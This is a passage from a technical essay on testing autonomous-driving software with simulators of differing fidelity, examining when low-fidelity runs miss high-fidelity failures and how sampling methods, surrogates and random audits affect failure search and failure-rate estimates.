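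The continuity view can still be defended in terms of the probability of failure. If arrival times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, a detection misses a 100-millisecond deadline about 3 times in 10 million when the average is 50 milliseconds, and 2.3% of the time when the average is 80. The chance of failure therefore rises gradually with the average arrival time, even though in any one run the detection is either on time or late. This fairly describes the flaky Apollo scenario that Huai and colleagues studied. But it doesn't help a search for near misses, because a run in which the detection arrives just in time looks like any other run unless someone records the arrival times.

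Differences in code are even harder to rank by size. One practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* pointed out that models developed in frameworks such as PyTorch may behave differently once engineers convert and optimize them for a vehicle's computer. Some of that difference is latency, which can be small or large, but the converted model is also a different program.

For Ariane 501, a defender of the view that these failures are extreme versions of small mismatches could treat the largest number the software can store as an adjustable setting. A number format with no limit would never overflow, so it would represent the low-fidelity module, and engineers could lower the limit step by step to the real 32,767. But the effect would be abrupt, because the flight would stay exactly the same until the limit fell below the largest value in the trajectory, and then both inertial reference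 units would shut down.

### Thresholds

For smooth equations and a run of fixed length, a standard theorem guarantees that the final state changes continuously with the parameters for as long as the solution exists. In the braking example, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance, with no jumps.

Driving software and the physical world also contain thresholds, where the theorem does not apply. Suppose the software brakes for a pedestrian only if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.50. At a constant confidence of 0.51, the car brakes at once for a pedestrian 60 m ahead and stops 49.5 m short, but at a constant 0.49 it never brakes and hits the pedestrian at full speed. Contact has a similar effect. A wheel that clears the end of a kerb by a centimetre carries straight on, while one that clips it by a centimetre may throw the car sideways. Thresholds also occur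 when a sensor saturates, as Schiaparelli's did, and when a car loses grip, because a skidding car follows different equations.

One reply is that noise blurs thresholds. If the detector produces 10 readings a second and the car has 4.4 seconds to start braking, it gets 44 chances to detect the pedestrian. Suppose the readings vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05:

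| Average confidence | Chance that no reading exceeds 0.50 in time |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05% |
| 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.35 | 94% |

The jump is now a steep slope. A low-fidelity simulator with perfect detection corresponds to a confidence of 1, far from the slope, so its runs don't show what happens at 0.40. Real readings are also less independent than this assumes. A coat that is hard to see in one reading will probably be hard to see in the next, which makes the slope somewhat more like a jump again.

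Another reply, that thresholds have near misses of their own, is true, but these occur in the quantity compared with the threshold, which may not be the quantity in the requirement. If a car brakes at a detector confidence of 0.51, just above a threshold of 0.5, it stops far from the pedestrian, and only the confidence shows how close it came to not braking. Engineers can look for such near misses only if their simulator contains that quantity, and a low-fidelity simulator without a detector has no confidence value to record.

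### A small mismatch with no near miss

The third premise can let engineers down even without a threshold in the equations. Suppose a system's deviation from normal operation, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = a + x²,

and that it fails if x reaches 1. The constant a is −0.01 in lofi and +0.01 in hifi, so the two rates always differ by 0.02.

In lofi, the rate is zero at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, where x² = 0.01. It is negative between these points and positive below −0.1, so every run that starts at or below 0 settles at −0.1. In hifi, the rate is never below 0.01, so x increases without limit from every starting point.

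If both simulators start at −0.1, the lofi run stays there, 1.1 away from failure. The hifi run has moved only to −0.08 after one second and to 0.02 after ten, but it reaches 1 and fails after 22.6 seconds. If engineers only allow starting points at or below 0, every lofi run stays at least 1 away from failure, while every hifi run fails if it lasts long enough.

Mathematicians call the change at a = 0 a *saddle-node bifurcation*. The system behaves like a ball in a dip beside a small hill. As a increases, the dip and the hill move towards each other, and at a = 0 they merge and disappear, leaving nothing to hold the ball.

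There are two good replies in defense of the continuity view. First, the outcomes are similar over a short run, with the two values of x differing by only 0.12 after ten seconds. Second, lofi failures exist just outside the permitted range, because any lofi run that starts above 0.1 runs away. A search over a wider range would find one. But engineers who tested only the range they expected would have no reason to widen it, because every lofi run they saw would be comfortably safe.

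### The hawkmoth dispute

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about climate models, whose equations never exactly match the real climate. Frigg and colleagues argue against the "closeness-to-goodness link", the assumption that a model close enough to the truth gives predictions accurate enough to be useful.

The example is a population of fish in a pond. If r is the population as a share of the maximum, the model predicts next week's value as 4r(1 − r). The true rule is 90% this formula and 10% a slightly different one. From the same starting point, the model and the true rule differ by at most 0.005 after one week.

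Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 starting values and compared the distributions these produced, which overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting distributions, the model's eight-week forecast was in line with the truth only about a quarter of the time and seriously misleading almost half the time. Even the four-week forecasts were too unreliable for setting betting odds. Simulated casinos that used them started with £1 million each, and all went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

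This mismatch starts small but grows, because the fish model roughly doubles a small difference every week on average. If an error of 0.005 enters each week and the existing error doubles, the total is 0.075 after four weeks and almost 1.3 after eight, which is more than the range of r.

The paper calls this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting state grow. Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by running a correct model from many plausible starting states and reporting probabilities, but if the model's equations are wrong, the probabilities will be wrong too.

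Frigg and colleagues also argue that the effect is likely to be widespread. A system is *structurally stable* if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its behaviour qualitatively the same. The mathematician Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a nonlinear model for predictions should have to show that it is structurally stable. They admit that they have a plausibility argument, not a proof, that instability leads to misleading probabilities.

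Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017; journal version 2019). They accept that errors in model structure sometimes ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. Their main objection is that a lack of structural stability does not imply large errors. For example, a frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable because even the slightest friction makes it eventually stop instead of swinging forever. Yet if friction shortens each swing by a millionth, the pendulum still has 99.6% of its original swing after 3,600 swings, so the frictionless model is excellent for most purposes.

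They also object to using the error after one step to measure how close two models are. In the equation dx/dt = a + x², a mismatch of 0.02 looks small beside the distance to failure, but it is twice the fastest rate at which x falls in lofi between −0.1 and 0.1. Structural stability would not have helped either, because the lofi equation keeps its resting point for any change in a smaller than 0.01, and the hifi equation is 0.02 away.

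Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both think structural error can be a serious problem in some cases, and they differ mainly over how many. Lam argues that structural stability matters because a qualitative change in behaviour can make a prediction useless, even if no one can quantify the change. But Lam also warns against reading Smale's theorem as a statement about "most" systems, and notes that whole classes of climate models could still be stable. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

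For simulator testing, the fish example refutes the idea that a small one-step mismatch guarantees similar verdicts, and the reply refutes the idea that verdicts must diverge whenever the models differ. Neither shows how a particular pair of simulators behaves. Climate scientists cannot rerun the climate, but engineers can run the high-fidelity simulator as often as their resources allow, so they are better placed to find out.

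The fish example is also less discouraging for a failure search than for a forecast. Suppose failure means a population below 5% after eight weeks. The model will often be wrong about whether a given starting population fails, because it magnifies small differences. But that magnification also means that within 0.007 of any starting value there is another from which the model reaches any chosen population after eight weeks. Every true failure therefore has a counterpart in the model very close by, which makes counterparts easy to find.

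### Three meanings of "extreme version"

Part of the disagreement over the continuity view comes from the phrase "an extreme version of a small mismatch", which can mean at least three things:

- **Same cause:** the failure comes from a difference between the simulators that is also present, in a milder form, in ordinary runs.
- **Small gap:** from any given state, the two simulators predict nearly the same next state.
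- **Reachable:** a local search that starts from lofi near misses finds the failure.

A failure can satisfy some of these conditions and not others. The system dx/dt = a + x² has a small gap, at least by the one-step measure, and the push that causes the failure is present from the start. But with starting points limited to 0 and below, there are no lofi near misses to search from. Conversely, the search by Koren and colleagues still reached a hifi failure with their LiDAR pair, which they describe as their most extreme difference in fidelity.

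The kinds of missing counterpart differ in the same way:

| Kind | Same cause? | Small gap? | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the search looks far enough |
| Too rare | Usually | Not always | Only if the search includes improbable or excluded scenarios |
| Mechanism absent | Sometimes | Not where the mechanism acts | Only by luck |
| Inexpressible | Depends on the omitted variable | Depends on the omitted variable | Only if the failure does not need that variable |

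The half-second detection delay fits all three meanings reasonably well. It affects every run, it is harmless when the pedestrian is far away, and low-fidelity simulation produces failures near it. Schiaparelli's long saturation flag was also a larger version of a small mismatch, in this case in the flag's duration, but it was much larger, and a search could have reached the failure only by including durations that nobody thought possible.

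Mechanisms that the simulator leaves out vary more in whether they have a milder form. Tyres slip a little in every bend, so engineers could measure a mild form of skidding by comparing a kinematic car model with a detailed one at moderate speeds. Ariane's faulty conversion worked correctly for every number up to 32,767, so comparing the real unit with the simulated one below that limit would have revealed no error to extrapolate from.

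Failures that low-fidelity simulation cannot represent can share a cause but differ in whether a search can reach them. A coat that the software never detects may be only a little darker than one that delays detection by half a second, but only the delay leads to a failure with a nearby counterpart in low-fidelity simulation.

So only some missed failures are small mismatches grown large. People who defend the continuity view tend to argue for a common cause or a small gap, but a search that starts in low-fidelity simulation depends on whether it can reach the failure from there. *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which sets out a vision for robust autonomy at DARPA, the US military's research agency, notes that methods for transferring learned behaviour to the real world typically assume a small gap between simulation and reality. It considers this assumption unsupported even for the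 most advanced simulators.

### Raising fidelity one part at a time

An experiment could settle the question for a given pair of simulators. Its starting point is a set of hifi failures that engineers found without using lofi. For each one, they would

1. run the matching scenario in lofi and record how close it comes to failing;
2. replace one part of the lofi simulator, such as its sensors or its vehicle dynamics, with the hifi version, and run the scenario again;
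3. continue until every part is the hifi version, repeating each run often enough to separate real changes from random variation;
4. note where the failure first appears and how the margin changed before that.

If the margin shrinks steadily from one setup to the next, the continuity view is right about that failure. If the margin stays the same and then collapses when one part of the setup changes, engineers should increase that part's fidelity in smaller steps, where possible.

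The equation dx/dt = a + x² shows what they might see. Suppose each run starts at −0.1 and lasts a minute:

| a | Result |
|---|---|
| −0.010 (lofi) | Stays at −0.10 |
| −0.006 | Approaches −0.08 |
| −0.002 | Approaches −0.04 |
| +0.002 | Fails after 60 seconds |
| +0.006 | Fails after 31 seconds |
| +0.010 (hifi) | Fails after 23 seconds |

The distance to failure barely changes before the system fails, but the system recovers more slowly from a small push. It takes about 5 seconds to recover most of the way at a = −0.010 and about 11 seconds at a = −0.002. Engineers who recorded only the distance to failure would miss this subtler warning.

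The order in which engineers replace the parts can change the apparent cause. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 14.5 m ahead of the car, the hifi detector takes 0.3 seconds, and the hifi brakes achieve 5 m/s² instead of 6:

| | Lofi brakes | Hifi brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lofi detection** | Stops in 10.5 m, passes | Stops in 12.5 m, passes |
| **Hifi detection** | Stops in 13.8 m, passes | Needs 15.9 m, fails |

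If engineers replace the detector first, the failure appears when they replace the brakes, so they may blame the brakes. If they replace the brakes first, they may blame the detector, although the failure requires both. With six parts there are 64 combinations, which may be too many to run. Engineers can instead add each high-fidelity part alone to the low-fidelity simulator, then remove each alone from the high-fidelity simulator, which takes 12 set-ups besides the two originals. In this example, neither part causes the failure when added alone, and removing either prevents it, so the engineers would see that it requires both.

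Some combinations of simulator parts are impossible. For example, a simulated laser scanner needs a three-dimensional scene to scan. Failures can also appear at one step and disappear at a later one, because an intermediate simulator may combine parts that work badly together. Engineers therefore need to record every step rather than stopping at the first failure.

Tests outside the driving loop can help identify the part responsible for a failure. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to find differences in dynamics, and comparing sensor data for matched states to find differences in observation. The same tests work between two simulators. Once the software is driving, feedback amplifies any kind of gap, so these tests help separate the original mismatch from its later growth. *Physical AI* also describes an "objective gap", where success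 in simulation doesn't mean success in reality. Two simulators can also differ only in how they detect failures, so engineers should apply the same failure check to both.

Several studies have run parts of such an experiment. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) replayed 50 recorded clips of a car following another vehicle or reacting to one that cuts in. One version fed perception results from the real drive straight to the later modules, and the other ran a sensor simulator and the perception software. The car's average drift from its real path was similar in both, which suggests the simulated sensors added little error. *R-CARLA* (2025), a racing simulator with interchangeable vehicle dynamics, found a larger effect. For a small race car, simulating the whole software pipeline reduced the difference between simulated and real lap times by 69%, 92% and 87%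 on three tracks. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared full simulation, a mix of real and simulated parts, and real driving.

Drift and lap times describe typical driving, though, and a rare failure can appear or disappear while they hardly change. A failure that occurs once in a thousand clips would probably not occur in a sample of 50.

Koren and colleagues came close to a sequence of this kind. They used three simulators of increasing fidelity, one with no tracking filter, one with the filter, and one with LiDAR, and compared each with the next. But the car and the pedestrian started from different positions in the LiDAR test, and the study did not follow any single failure through all three simulators.

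For their emergency-braking tests, Sorokin and colleagues changed perception and vehicle dynamics together. They found that the two simulators' results differ mostly in safety-critical situations. The continuity view predicts this, because a small mismatch can turn a pass into a failure when a run is already close to failing. But a mechanism missing from the low-fidelity simulator would produce the same pattern if it acts mainly in hard braking or sharp bends. The margins by which the missed failures passed in low fidelity would help to distinguish the two explanations, since the continuity view predicts that most of these margins were narrow.

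Adding two more set-ups would be more informative. One would combine the detailed physics with true pedestrian positions, and the other would combine LiDAR with a car that moves according to the bicycle model. Running 100 missed failures five times in each would take 1,000 tests, or a little over eight hours of computing at about 30 seconds per test.

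## What is lost when low-fidelity results steer the search

Engineers must find a failure that low-fidelity simulation missed before they can trace its cause. Most methods that combine simulators use low-fidelity results to decide which scenarios to run in high fidelity, so if low-fidelity simulation never produces a kind of failure, the scenarios that cause it may get few high-fidelity runs or none.

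Such a gap matters more to engineers who want to know how often the car fails than to those who want examples of failures to fix. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* that research has tended to treat these goals separately.

*Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) distinguishes three strategies. Adaptation updates the low-fidelity model with high-fidelity results, fusion combines the outputs of both models, and filtering runs the high-fidelity model only where low-fidelity results indicate it is worthwhile. All three keep running the high-fidelity model to guarantee the accuracy of the final result. For a failure rate, this guarantee usually applies to the average over many repetitions or to the limit of very many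 runs, so a single search with a limited budget can still miss a whole kind of failure.

### Importance sampling and the support condition

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo sampling: draw scenarios as often as they occur in normal operation, run them in hifi and count the failures. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for this with weights. If a scenario x occurs with probability p(x) and engineers draw it with probability q(x), a failure in that scenario counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. For N runs, the estimate is

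(1/N) × the sum of F(x) p(x)/q(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the run fails in hifi and 0 if it passes.

In *multifidelity* importance sampling, low-fidelity results determine the sampling distribution q, and high-fidelity simulation determines which sampled scenarios fail. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, however inaccurate the low-fidelity simulation is, provided that q(x) is above zero for every scenario x that can occur and fails in high fidelity. This *support condition* is necessary because weighting cannot correct for failures that are never sampled.

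Suppose a car fails in 0.2% of hifi scenarios. Half of these failures are collisions with pedestrians who step out close to the car, and lofi flags all of them. The other half are skids on wet bends, which lofi cannot produce because it does not model tyres. Lofi flags 1% of all scenarios, and a tenth of those fail in hifi, close to the share Sorokin and colleagues measured for one driving system.

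If engineers draw 1,000 high-fidelity runs only from the flagged scenarios, about 100 fail. They have sampled each of these scenarios 100 times as often as it occurs, so each failure has a weight of 0.01 and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.001. The standard error calculated from these runs is about 0.0001, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0008 to 0.0012. The true rate is 0.002, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 0.001.

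The engineers can satisfy the support condition by drawing 10% of the runs from all scenarios at their natural frequency. A skid then has a weight of 10, because they draw unflagged scenarios a tenth as often as in Monte Carlo sampling. But the 100 runs drawn this way contain no skid about 90% of the time (0.999^100), and the estimate is then still about 0.001, with the same small standard error. If one skid occurs, it adds 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the estimate rises to 0.011, more than five times the true rate. The estimates average 0.002, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

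| How engineers choose 1,000 hifi runs | Average estimate | Chance of seeing a skid | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scenarios only | 0.001 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| 90% flagged, 10% ordinary | 0.002 | 10% | 0.0032 |
| 50% flagged, 50% ordinary | 0.002 | 39% | 0.0014 |
| Ordinary only (Monte Carlo) | 0.002 | 63% | 0.0014 |

When lofi misses half of the failures, the 90:10 split estimates the rate less precisely than a method that ignores lofi. The best split in this example would be about 92% ordinary runs, and even that lowers the standard deviation only to 0.0011. If lofi flagged every failure, sampling only flagged scenarios would give an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.00013, less than a tenth of the Monte Carlo figure. The method can therefore make the estimate much more precise or less precise, depending on the share of failures that lofi misses,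 which the engineers don't know.

### Softer ways to follow the lofi simulator

Published methods avoid the hard cut-off between flagged and unflagged scenarios. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, draw scenarios with a probability proportional to

p(x) exp(−ℓ tanh h(x)),

where h is the lofi margin, which is negative for a failure, and ℓ sets how strongly lofi steers the sampling. The function tanh squeezes the margin into the range from −1 to 1, so the probability never reaches zero and the support condition holds.

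The chance of drawing a scenario that lofi passes comfortably can still be very small. In one demonstration, ℓ is 5. Relative to how often each occurs, the method then draws a severe lofi failure about 22,000 times (e^10) as often as a comfortable lofi pass, and a scenario right at the edge of failure about 150 times as often. The method should therefore do well on displaced failures, which are near misses in lofi, but it does badly on skids that lofi passes by a wide margin.

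The same weakness appears in Cheng and Doostan's limit on the estimate's variance. One factor in that limit is the true failure rate plus (e^ℓ − 1) times the probability of a missed failure. With ℓ = 5 and the numbers from the example, this factor is about 0.15, compared with 0.002 if the low-fidelity simulation missed no failures. Cheng and Doostan note that measuring the probability of a missed failure would take too many high-fidelity runs to be practical.

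A lower ℓ would help, but choosing it well raises the same problem. One option is to run a small pilot of random hifi simulations and pick the ℓ with the lowest estimated variance. At a failure rate of 0.002, a pilot of 100 runs has an 82% chance of containing no failures, in which case it gives no guidance. The alternative is to use lofi failures in place of hifi failures, but then the failures that lofi misses don't affect the choice. Cheng and Doostan mostly test their method on failure rates between 1% and 5%, where a pilot is much more informative.

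*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) replaces the lofi simulator with a *surrogate*, a statistical model fitted to earlier hifi runs. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried scenario with an uncertainty that grows with distance from scenarios already tried. In each round, the method chooses a share of the new runs without the surrogate, sampling scenarios at their natural frequencies. This share shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of such runs grows without limit, so the method eventually samples every region.

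In a two-variable test with four separate failure regions, the five starting runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. The total failure probability was 0.00199, and the estimate of it settled after about 100 runs. This is far better than the 90:10 split in the driving example. The ordinary runs probably contributed little, because a few dozen of them would rarely hit such small regions. The method more likely succeeded because the surrogate's predictions were uncertain in untested regions and because failures depended fairly smoothly on its two input variables. A surrogate would have the same advantage with wet bends if wetness were one of its inputs, but without that input, skids would look like random noise.

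### Correcting a low-fidelity estimate

Engineers can also start with the lofi failure rate, which they can measure precisely with millions of cheap runs, and correct it:

hifi failure rate = lofi failure rate − rate of spurious failures + rate of missed failures.

In the example, subtracting the spurious failures and adding the missed ones gives a corrected estimate of 0.010 − 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.002. Engineers measure both corrections by running scenarios in both simulators. If they pick only scenarios that fail in lofi, they can measure the spurious failures but not the missed ones, and the corrected estimate is again 0.001. Measuring the missed failures requires hifi runs of scenarios that pass in lofi. Even if engineers draw 1,000 paired scenarios at their natural frequency, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no missed failures.

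The correction can also add noise. Here the 1,000 pairs would contain about nine spurious failures and one missed failure, and chance variation in those numbers gives the corrected estimate a standard deviation of 0.0032, more than twice that of plain Monte Carlo. *Control variates* reduce this problem by giving the lofi results an adjustable weight β:

estimate = hifi average + β × (lofi average over many runs − lofi average over the paired runs).

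The difference in brackets is zero on average, so errors in the lofi model do not bias the estimate (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026, *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*). With unlimited lofi runs and the best β, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two models. In the example, the correlation between lofi and hifi verdicts is only 0.22, so the variance falls by about 5%.

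The correlation between lofi and hifi safety margins across all scenarios mostly describes ordinary driving, because failures are too rare to affect it much. Suppose the hifi margin averages 20 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. The lofi margin is identical except in one scenario in a thousand, where the hifi car fails and the lofi car passes by 50 m. If those scenarios make up half of all hifi failures, lofi misses half the failures, yet the correlation is still about 0.99. Chaudhuri and Willcox rightly say that a model with a systematic error can still be useful if it follows the trends of the better model, but a high overall correlation does not show that lofi follows those trends where the car fails.

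Renganathan and Booth also use this kind of correction, with the surrogate in place of the low-fidelity simulator. As their equations stand, most or all of the high-fidelity runs used to compute the correction were also used to train the surrogate. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces its training runs exactly, so it has no error at those runs, and they add nothing to the correction. To check a surrogate for missed failures, engineers need high-fidelity runs that they did not use to train it.

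### A test on recorded driving

Sinha and colleagues at Waymo pursued both goals at once. Their method, Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS), fits a Gaussian process to results from both simulators. It then chooses the scenarios and simulators with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the failure rate per unit of computation. This favours common types of scenario that the search has not yet explored.

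The test used 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. For each continuation, Sinha and colleagues took the lowest time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if they kept moving as they were. A stretch counted as a failure if the 25th percentile of these times was at or below a threshold, set so that 1% of stretches failed. The high-fidelity result used all 32 continuations, while the low-fidelity result used five of them and took 5/32 of the computation.

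Every method started with a random batch worth 20 hifi runs, followed by two batches worth 15 each. It then drew about 2,250 stretches by importance sampling and evaluated all of them in hifi:

| Method | Share of all failures found | Standard deviation of the estimated rate, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS, with both simulators | 51% | 9% |
| The same method with hifi only | 39% | 10% |
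| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 21% |
| Monte Carlo | 5% | 37% |

Adding the low-fidelity simulator increased the number of failures found by almost a third but hardly changed the precision of the estimated failure rate. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst results so far. By the last batch it was sampling stretches with low times to collision, but it found few of the failures because its sampling had concentrated on some failure regions at the expense of the rest. A search can therefore miss whole kinds of failure even when it uses no low-fidelity simulator.

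The final step of BAMS is unbiased because every stretch has some chance of selection and high-fidelity simulation determines the outcome. That chance is proportional to the predicted failure probability raised to the power 2.5, so the method draws a stretch with a predicted probability of 50% about 100,000 times as often as one with 0.5%. It will therefore rarely find failures to which the model assigns a low probability.

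The experiment provides little evidence about missing mechanisms, because its lofi results are a random subset of the hifi results. They are noisier but omit no mechanism that hifi includes. Sinha and colleagues mention simulators that need less compute and do omit mechanisms, such as ones where other road users don't react to the car. Repeating the test with one of those would be more informative, particularly since they already have a hifi result for every stretch and can count what each method misses.

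### When a learned correlation chooses the simulator

Bayesian optimization looks for the scenario with the lowest safety margin. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. Shahrooei and colleagues extended it to several simulators by assuming that

hifi margin = η × lofi margin + gap,

where η is a constant and the gap is a separate Gaussian process. The algorithm estimates both from the runs. For every possible next run, it calculates how much the result would narrow down the location of the lowest hifi margin, divides this by the cost of the simulator, and picks the run with the highest value.

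This works well if the relation between the simulators is similar everywhere. Suppose the algorithm has compared them only on dry roads, where η is about 1 and the hifi margin is 0.3 m smaller on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. On a wet bend, the lofi run passes with a margin of 5 m. With no hifi run nearby, the model applies the typical gap and predicts a hifi margin of 4.7 m. A failure would be more than nine standard deviations from that prediction, so a hifi run there seems unnecessary and the algorithm doesn't choose one, although a single run would correct the model in that area.

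The 2023 experiments could not show this problem, because their low-fidelity simulators differed from the high-fidelity one only in added sensor noise or in rounding to two decimal places. Using them cut the number of high-fidelity runs by roughly 10% to 24% on average, depending on the task and the kind of error, but for the simulated lunar lander, the worst failure was milder than the one found with high fidelity alone. The lowest margin averaged −0.36 with the noisy simulator and −0.49 with the rounded one, compared with −0.55 for the search that used only high fidelity.

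The follow-up study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, used larger differences, such as fewer cars on the road and more cautious drivers. With two simulators, the algorithm made 200 runs per search:

| Task | Share of runs in hifi | Reduction in cost per failure, compared with hifi only |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 23% | 32% |
| Lunar lander | 27% | 65% |
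| Highway | 11% | 26% |
| Merging | 8% | 3% |
| Roundabout | 13% | 70% |

Searches steered by low-fidelity results took less computation per failure in all five tasks. For the same number of runs, however, the high-fidelity search found more real failures in every task except the lunar lander. The low-fidelity lander simulation had no wind, so omitting a variable evidently doesn't always hurt a search, although it is unclear from the counts whether this search missed failures that needed wind.

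In the merging task, 8% of the 200 runs were high-fidelity, which left about 17 such runs to explore nine variables. When the researchers added a third, medium-fidelity simulator, the high-fidelity share rose to 50% and the saving rose from 3% to 58%. One possible explanation is that the two-simulator version relied too heavily on the low-fidelity simulator, though the study doesn't test this.

The study also adjusts the simulators' relative costs for how similar their trajectories are, which reduces the apparent advantage of a poor lofi simulator. It measures this similarity on ten trajectories per task, which would rarely include a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. It measures reliability as the share of reported failures that are confirmed in hifi. This penalizes spurious failures, but a search that missed nine tenths of all hifi failures could still score 100%.

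### Puddles that the simple model leaves out

In Beard and Baheri's grid experiment, the lofi model ignores puddles. The adversary cannot cross puddles as easily as it does in lofi, so some of the failures found there are spurious. The agent under test can also get stuck, which allows failures that do not occur in lofi. It has a 20% chance of moving at each attempt, so about half the time (0.8³) it is still in the puddle after three attempts, and an adversary that arrives three steps late may still catch it.

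The algorithm starts in the low-fidelity simulator and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It moves up to high fidelity after ten familiar steps in a row. If it then meets five unfamiliar steps in a row that are also unfamiliar in low fidelity, it goes back down, where exploring takes less computation. When it plans in low fidelity, it uses high-fidelity results wherever it has enough of them, so once it has learned about a puddle in high fidelity, it no longer plans as if the puddle were dry ground.

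The algorithm also caps an action's high-fidelity value at its low-fidelity value plus a tolerance β, as Cutler and colleagues' learner does. A small β could rule out waiting beside a puddle before the algorithm had tried it. Beard and Baheri set β so high that the cap never excluded an action, so the low-fidelity results only gave the search a head start.

This fits the results, in which the sixfold early advantage over high-fidelity search alone disappeared as both searches converged. Beard and Baheri also lowered the reward for a key step in any trajectory the algorithm had settled on, to push it towards new ones. With the largest penalty, the search found up to 15% more failures.

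The experiment is a favourable case because two agents on a 4 × 4 grid have only 256 combinations of positions, so a search can eventually try them all. A driving search can never try every possibility, so it may never find the failures it misses early on. The final check in high-fidelity simulation removes spurious failures but cannot add those the search missed.

### What the safeguards cost

The most straightforward safeguard is to reserve some hifi runs and choose them without lofi. The number needed depends on how common the missed failures are. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, engineers need about three divided by the probability of a missed failure:

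| Probability of a missed failure | Reserved hifi runs | Time on one machine at 30 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | nearly 3 years |

If only 10% of the runs are reserved, the whole search has to be ten times as long as the reserved runs alone. Reserving runs is therefore a practical way to find common blind spots, but not very rare ones unless engineers have many machines.

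*Random audits* apply the same idea to lofi passes alone, with engineers rerunning a random sample of them in hifi. If lofi flags only 1% of scenarios, an audit needs almost as many runs as a general reserve, but if it flags half of them, an audit needs half as many. If none of n audited passes fails in hifi, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of lofi passes are missed failures. With 100 such audits, they would have to report a failure rate of 0.001 from flagged scenarios plus up to 0.03 from the rest, because the runs don't support a figure as precise as 0.001 ± 0.0001.

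Differential adaptive stress testing actively searches for disagreement. If engineers ran the same car in lofi and hifi, the adversary's reward, adapted from Lee and colleagues' comparison of two collision-avoidance systems, would consist of

- a bonus if the car fails in hifi, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it passes;
- a penalty if the car fails in lofi, or a bonus equal to the miss distance if it passes;
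- the log-probabilities of the disturbances, so that likely runs score higher.

The bonus for a large miss distance in low-fidelity simulation directs the search towards high-fidelity failures that are not even near misses in low fidelity. A search that starts from low-fidelity failures, such as the backward algorithm, is least likely to reach these failures.

Lee and colleagues run both simulations with the same random seeds, so the disturbances match until the two systems behave differently. This would not work directly for simulators of different fidelity. If the high-fidelity simulator draws extra random numbers for LiDAR noise, the same seed soon makes the pedestrian move differently in each simulator. Engineers would have to generate the shared disturbances separately and give them to both.

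The main obstacle to searching in high fidelity is the number of runs. In the test of ACAS X against TCAS, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each, or 8.1 million pairs of simulations. The 27,000 highest-scoring paths contained 28 near mid-air collisions, from ten of the encounters. At 30 seconds per high-fidelity run, the same search would take almost eight years on one machine. A search of ten starting situations would take about ten days. It could find examples of missed failures but not show how often they occur, and finding none would prove little.

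Engineers can find failures with far fewer audits if they know what low-fidelity simulation leaves out. Suppose skids occur in one scenario in a thousand, and all of them happen on wet bends, which make up 5% of scenarios. Then 2% of wet-bend scenarios produce a skid, so about 150 audits of wet bends give a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 3,000 audits across all scenarios. When engineers estimate the overall skid rate, they can weight the results to correct for the extra wet bends. Some audits should still cover the other scenarios, because the simulation may leave out things nobody has thought of.

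## How often low-fidelity simulators miss failures in practice

The number of audits engineers need depends on how common missed failures are. A few studies have measured this by running the same scenarios in two simulators, or in a simulator and on a real vehicle. The *agreement rate* is the share of scenarios that get the same verdict in both, and *failure recall* is the share of hifi failures that also fail in lofi. The two can differ widely. If 5 of 100 scenarios fail in hifi and all 100 pass in lofi, the agreement rate is 95% and the failure recall is zero.

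### 592 scenarios in two simulators

The most direct measurement comes from Sorokin and colleagues, who ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. Autoware Mini, a complete driving system that the University of Tartu uses on a Lexus, faced crossing pedestrians and cars cutting in. It ran in its own simple simulator and in CARLA. FrenetiX, a motion planner that the Technical University of Munich uses on a Volkswagen van, had to change lanes on a busy highway. It ran in CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional, and in BeamNG.tech, which models how a car's body deforms.

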